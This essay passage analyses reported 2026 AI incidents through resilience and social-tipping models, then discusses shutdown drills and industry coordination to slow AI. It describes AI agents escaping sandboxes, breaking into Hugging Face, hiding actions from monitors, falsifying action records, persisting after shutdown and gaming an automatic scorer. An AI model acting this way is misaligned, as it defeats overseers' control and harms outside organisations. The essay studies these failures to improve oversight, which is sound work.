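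On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October.

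The September pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the restart. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through flaws that the company then fixed. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

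Outside investigators were more cautious. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

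In November, California sued OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general counts at least 80 incidents, including alleged access to government databases of sensitive health information. Inc. Russia adds that the complaint mentions Australian government sites. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

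### How much can 80 recoveries prove?

Basin stability is the chance that a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. It can quantify ecological resilience, and *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) uses it this way for a model of climate tipping. The value depends on which disturbances researchers choose.

The fold equation shows why that choice matters. Suppose shocks push x down by anything from 0 to 0.4, with every size equally likely and time to recover in between. The system always returns, whether r is 0 or −0.3. If the shocks range from 0 to 2 instead, it returns 50% of the time at r = 0 but only 22% of the time at r = −0.3. A record of only the smaller shocks would not reveal this difference.

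*Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (2021) says that estimating basin stability from a single historical record requires a long record, time for the system to settle between disturbances, and disturbances large enough to carry it into other basins. The AI incidents of 2026 do not meet the last requirement. People still ran the companies, networks and governments that responded, so nobody observed a crossing into a general loss of control.

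Even if all future disturbances resembled past ones, the record would leave considerable uncertainty. If California's figure is right, the 80 incidents were independent and people recovered from every one, the chance of failing to recover from the next could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. With only three incidents, it could be as high as 63%. In fact, the incidents were not independent, because many involved the same company, similar models and shared weaknesses.

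The frequency of disturbances also matters. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) studies systems repeatedly hit by large shocks. If the shocks are far enough apart, their risks compound. A system with a 99% chance of surviving each shock has a 30% chance of lasting ten years if shocks arrive monthly, but only about a 0.5% chance if they arrive weekly. Shocks that arrive before the system has recovered can do more damage than this calculation allows for. The keys that agents left inside OpenAI's systems in July are an example of incomplete recovery.

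*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's August account of its reforms, says that staff who receive an alert of the highest severity must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should improve engineering resilience by speeding up responses. It would widen the margin, letting people survive larger failures, only if the pause also worked against larger groups of agents, or against agents that had reached computers outside OpenAI's control.

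### Early loss of control, or security failures that people can fix?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, fairly obvious falsifications.

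Cotra thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. These agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Later groups of agents might hide better, so she is not sure people will get another warning this clear.

Her 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale on which takeover is 100%. Most of the agents' work served the narrow aim of fooling an automatic scorer. One reader of the essay suggested that they were simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This explanation makes it less likely that the agents had a settled wish for power, but it is only partly reassuring, because it would mean they broke into another company's systems without such a wish.

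OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" but also describes faults it can correct. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers' systems. When the company later added its usual ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

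These findings are strong evidence that better practice would have prevented this attack. They are weaker evidence that it would prevent the next one, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and in June staff did not do so effectively. The September escape, after two months of repairs, suggests that fixing known faults was not enough.

Both readings could be right, if people can correct each fault but the margin is shrinking as AI systems become more capable. One piece of evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which reported that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it, so the same obstacle led to a larger disturbance. Better safeguards can widen the margin again, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The number of reported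 incidents can't be used to tell, because OpenAI was also searching its past records more thoroughly.

The budworm forest suggests that companies create a danger if they contain each incident and then return to the same plans, because they leave in place the growing capability and use of agents that make a large failure possible. The comparison gives no reason to let AI incidents run unchecked, because they do not reduce the danger by themselves the way an outbreak does by killing the mature trees. They reduce it only if people respond by limiting what agents can reach or by delaying stronger models until their safeguards work. OpenAI's pauses did some of this, though mostly for weeks at a time.

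### Drills that would measure the margin

To measure ecological resilience, a company would have to increase the size of a simulated failure until its response no longer worked. It could start with ten harmless programs that ignore an order to stop, then a hundred, then a thousand, and count how many were still running after 30 minutes. It could repeat the drill with the main monitor switched off, some of the logs falsified, or several senior staff unavailable. The aim would be to find the smallest combination of failures that the responders could not handle.

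OpenAI's tests during the September pause covered part of this, since its agents looked for ways to escape. A full drill would start after an escape and test whether people could end it. It should include copies that are missing from the responders' list. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family involved in the attack, but six days later it found another version still running.

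Some drills should exclude AI assistance. METR's investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If people can contain a failure only with the help of similar systems, one shared fault could affect both the systems that fail and those used to contain them.

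The rest of society also has to be able to cope with a shutdown. A company may have a working off switch that its government would never let it use because too many essential services would stop. Hospitals, banks and ministries could test this by switching off their AI services for an hour, then a day, then a week, with staff ready to restore them if anyone was in danger. Regional drills could switch off AI services at several organisations at once, to find out whether their backup plans depend on the same people.

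To show with 95% confidence that people recover from at least 95% of failures of a given kind, an organisation would need 59 successful independent drills in a row. Random drills would also miss rare weak points, so some teams should search for them deliberately. An AI that recognised a drill might behave differently, which is another reason to use simple programs for the basic shutdown tests.

Investigators could also learn more from real incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could rerun an incident in a sealed copy of the system, with more time or fewer safeguards, to see how far the agent might have gone. OpenAI has begun to give METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to its internal systems,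 according to Inc. Russia, but Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

No drill can safely reproduce a general loss of control. The largest tests would have to use isolated copies of networks, and people would have to extrapolate from the results to the real world. People could still learn from these tests that a shutdown method that works on a hundred agents fails on ten thousand, and then delay any system that might produce a failure of that size.

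## Social tipping: could people change course quickly?

A company that delays a dangerous AI system may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so delays will probably stay short unless many companies and governments change course at about the same time. Some researchers hope for a positive social tipping point, a threshold past which a desired change in behaviour, norms or policy spreads by itself. In 2026, calls to slow AI down spread quickly among the people who build it. Whether this began such a change depends on why each new supporter joined and what they gave up by joining.

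### One person's change of mind

The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter both developed threshold models of group behaviour in the 1970s. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling applied his to applause, jaywalking, bank runs and revolutions, and his main finding was that the same group can settle at several levels of participation. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold. For a riot, this is the share of the group that the person must see join before joining too. "Instigators" have a threshold of zero, so they will riot even if no one else does.

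Suppose that 100 people will each join once a certain number of others have, and that these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person joins alone, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 have joined. If the second person instead needs to see two others join, the first person joins and nobody follows. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, so an opinion poll could not have told the two crowds apart.

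The size of a movement is therefore a poor guide to how many people privately support it. The example also shows why threshold models are hard to test. Researchers rarely know people's thresholds beforehand, and afterwards they can find a set of thresholds to fit any outcome.

### Changing a convention for ten cents a time

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, avoided this problem by creating conventions and then trying to overturn them. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, every player was paired with a random partner, and both suggested a name for the same pictured face. They gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

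People working secretly with the researchers then began to use a different name and never gave it up. In five groups they made up less than 25% of the members, and all five attempts failed. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups they made up between 25 and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person was enough to turn failure into success.

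The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in these groups probably lay in between. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model the threshold depends mainly on how many past rounds people remember, and it rises if people prefer the old name.

The experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can tip a convention, but it didn't test whether the change would last without that minority, because its members kept using the new name until the game ended. Experiments on AI agents have tested this by removing the committed agents. The experiment also left out most of what makes political change hard. Neither name was better, nobody earned a living from the old one, and no participant had more power than another. Participants lost nothing by switching once enough of their partners had switched. By contrast,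 a company that slows its AI research gives up income, and it may lose more if its rivals don't slow down too.

### How the world gave up CFCs

Powerful companies accepted a costly change under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, helped lead an industry alliance against further limits.

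In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1986 the industry alliance said it would accept international limits. DuPont had largely stopped developing substitutes a few years earlier because they would have cost more than CFCs and no law created a market for them. It now said substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments acted.

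The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It would take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to act alone. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out.

Even then, DuPont's chairman told three US senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. China and India then joined, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

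Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position. The scientific evidence had grown stronger, but the company also expected an American law that would have bound it but not its foreign competitors, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures were crucial because they made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose, for example, that each of five firms can slow down at a cost of 3, and that each firm that does so makes all five safer by an amount worth 1. If all five slow down, each gains 2. But whatever the others do, a firm that slows down gets only 1 back for its 3, so none of them does. Now suppose that every firm that has slowed down can impose a penalty of 1 on each firm that hasn't. This creates a tipping point at three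 firms, because a fourth then loses 2 by joining them and 3 by staying out, so it joins.

The change has also lasted. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery. The protocol survived this violation partly because scientists could detect it in air samples.

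The speed of the ozone response is less encouraging. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont took another six months to accept a phase-out.

### When opinion moves and the law doesn't

Public alarm can also fade without changing the law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gallup found that 58% of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales that month, up from 43% a year earlier, and around 90% supported background checks on all buyers in polls. In April 2013 a bill to extend those checks won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. By that autumn, support for stricter laws had fallen to 49%. A few states tightened their laws, but Congress passed no significant gun safety law until 2022.

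Support for the bill was far above Centola's 25%, but it put little pressure on the senators who opposed it. Many of those senators came from states where opponents of gun control based their votes on the issue and supporters mostly didn't. A minority with a veto can keep a policy in place no matter how many people change their minds.

Cases like this are easy to overlook because people tend to look for tipping points in movements that succeeded. Manjana Milkoreit warned in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023) that researchers were overusing the term. She later co-authored Abrams and colleagues' defence of the term, which accepts part of the criticism. They say that social scientists have studied how change spreads more carefully than whether it has a threshold or whether it lasts.

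They reply that, in climate policy, governments can make tipping more likely even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. When people buy electric cars, companies build more chargers and make batteries more cheaply, which makes the cars more attractive to the next buyers. The threshold depends on at least six conditions, including fuel prices, battery range and subsidies, so a government that can't change one can work on another.

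This is useful advice, but a threshold that depends on six conditions is as hard to test as the Silicon Boundaries. The policies may still be worth adopting, since cheaper batteries and more chargers help drivers whether or not sales reach a tipping point.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared in late July, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Within about a day it had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, later counted more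 than 1,300.

If people had been signing because others had, the total should have kept growing quickly. The organisers had probably collected most of the names before publication, so the letter showed how many people already agreed. Signing also committed people to very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

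On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the essay's three proposed stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same commitment, while Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

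Altman's commitment is the best evidence of self-reinforcing change, because one company adopted a practice soon after a rival had. OpenAI has since begun letting outside evaluators in.

Amodei describes a feedback loop that might spread such practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may name a practice only to impress Anthropic. That would mislead the rivals but might still push them to copy the practice. The loop is plausible for measures that demand little of a company, such as hosting evaluators. It would be much weaker for a long delay, which could hurt a company more than losing a few recruits.

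Concern also spread outside the industry. Jasmine Sun says on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people already angry about data centres joined forces with those worried about uncontrolled AI agents, although the two groups had long distrusted each other. In a threshold model, a new group like this can add enough people to keep a movement growing when it would otherwise stop.

Governments moved much less. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

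On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord is voluntary.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for keeping it under human control.

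In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed giving the government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

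By early December, statements had spread quickly, one practice had passed from one company to another, and one company had reported a costly delay. None of this shows that the change had become self-reinforcing. It all followed a series of alarming incidents, and people may speak up at about the same time because they have read the same news. The evidence would be stronger if companies kept adopting these practices during a year without such incidents, or if sceptical companies adopted them because customers or governments had begun to penalise those that did not.

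### What a fast response would need

People first need to know that others will act if they do. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the July letter, thinks its main value is building shared awareness that companies need to coordinate. A conditional pledge could go further. In the crowd that stalled after one person, everyone was willing to join if enough others did. If all 100 had privately told an organiser their thresholds, the organiser could have announced that they would all join together.

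A conditional pledge can help even when no firm wants to slow down first. In the five-firm example, suppose there are no penalties but the pledge binds only if all five sign. If the other four sign, the last firm gets 2 by signing and nothing by refusing, because a refusal means nobody slows down. All five should therefore sign. The Montreal Protocol had a similar clause, which delayed its start until enough countries had ratified it.

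But once all five have signed, each can still gain by secretly going back to full speed. The firms need a way to check on each other, which is harder for AI than for CFCs. Nathan Lambert argues on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed one measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how poorly a model predicts text before further training. Perplexity would be easy to compare if all companies used the same hidden text, but it would miss gains from later training. Evaluators inside the companies could look for those gains.

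| | CFCs in the late 1980s | Leading AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of joining | about 2% of DuPont's revenue at stake | delays to the companies' main product |
| Alternative product | expected within about five years | none that could do the same work |
| How others could check | trade records and air samples | evaluators in some companies, no agreed measure of pace |
| Penalty for staying out | trade restrictions | none tied to the pace of development |

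A penalty encourages a country to join a slowdown only if joining removes the penalty. American limits on chip exports apply to China however fast or slowly it develops AI, so they give it no reason to slow down and do not fill the gap in the last row.

Slowing down may set the United States back less against China than American officials fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't copy or learn from American advances. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. The article concludes that limits on American research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. However, a slowdown would also give Chinese companies a reason to rely less on American work.

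Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Governments could remove it by exempting safety agreements from that law.

### Making a new norm hard to undo

Hysteresis could also work in people's favour. Suppose that 100 AI companies are deciding whether to admit outside evaluators. Ten will do so in any case, ten never will, and the other 80 will if at least 40 other companies do. At first only ten take part. If a government pays 30 of the 80 to join for a year, the total reaches 40 and the other 50 follow. When the payments stop, all 90 stay, because each still has 89 others taking part. To reverse the change, opponents would have to get more than 50 companies to leave at once.

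A norm that is harder to start is also easier to lose. If the 80 companies wait for 70 others instead of 40, the government has to bring in 60 to start the change, and opponents can undo it by persuading just over 20 to leave. A campaign that barely succeeds under great pressure may therefore need protection for years.

Companies that had closed their CFC plants and redesigned their refrigerators had little reason to go back. AI companies would also find it hard to drop outside evaluators if insurers, customers and government contracts all required them. Laws would make this harder still, and speakers on *ModelTalk* doubt that any voluntary measure will last without laws behind it.

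Weak norms can become entrenched too. If the White House accord became the accepted standard, companies might build their safety departments around its auditors and committees, and then resist evaluators who could delay a release. Governments could reduce this risk by giving the accord an end date, so that companies would have to renegotiate it.
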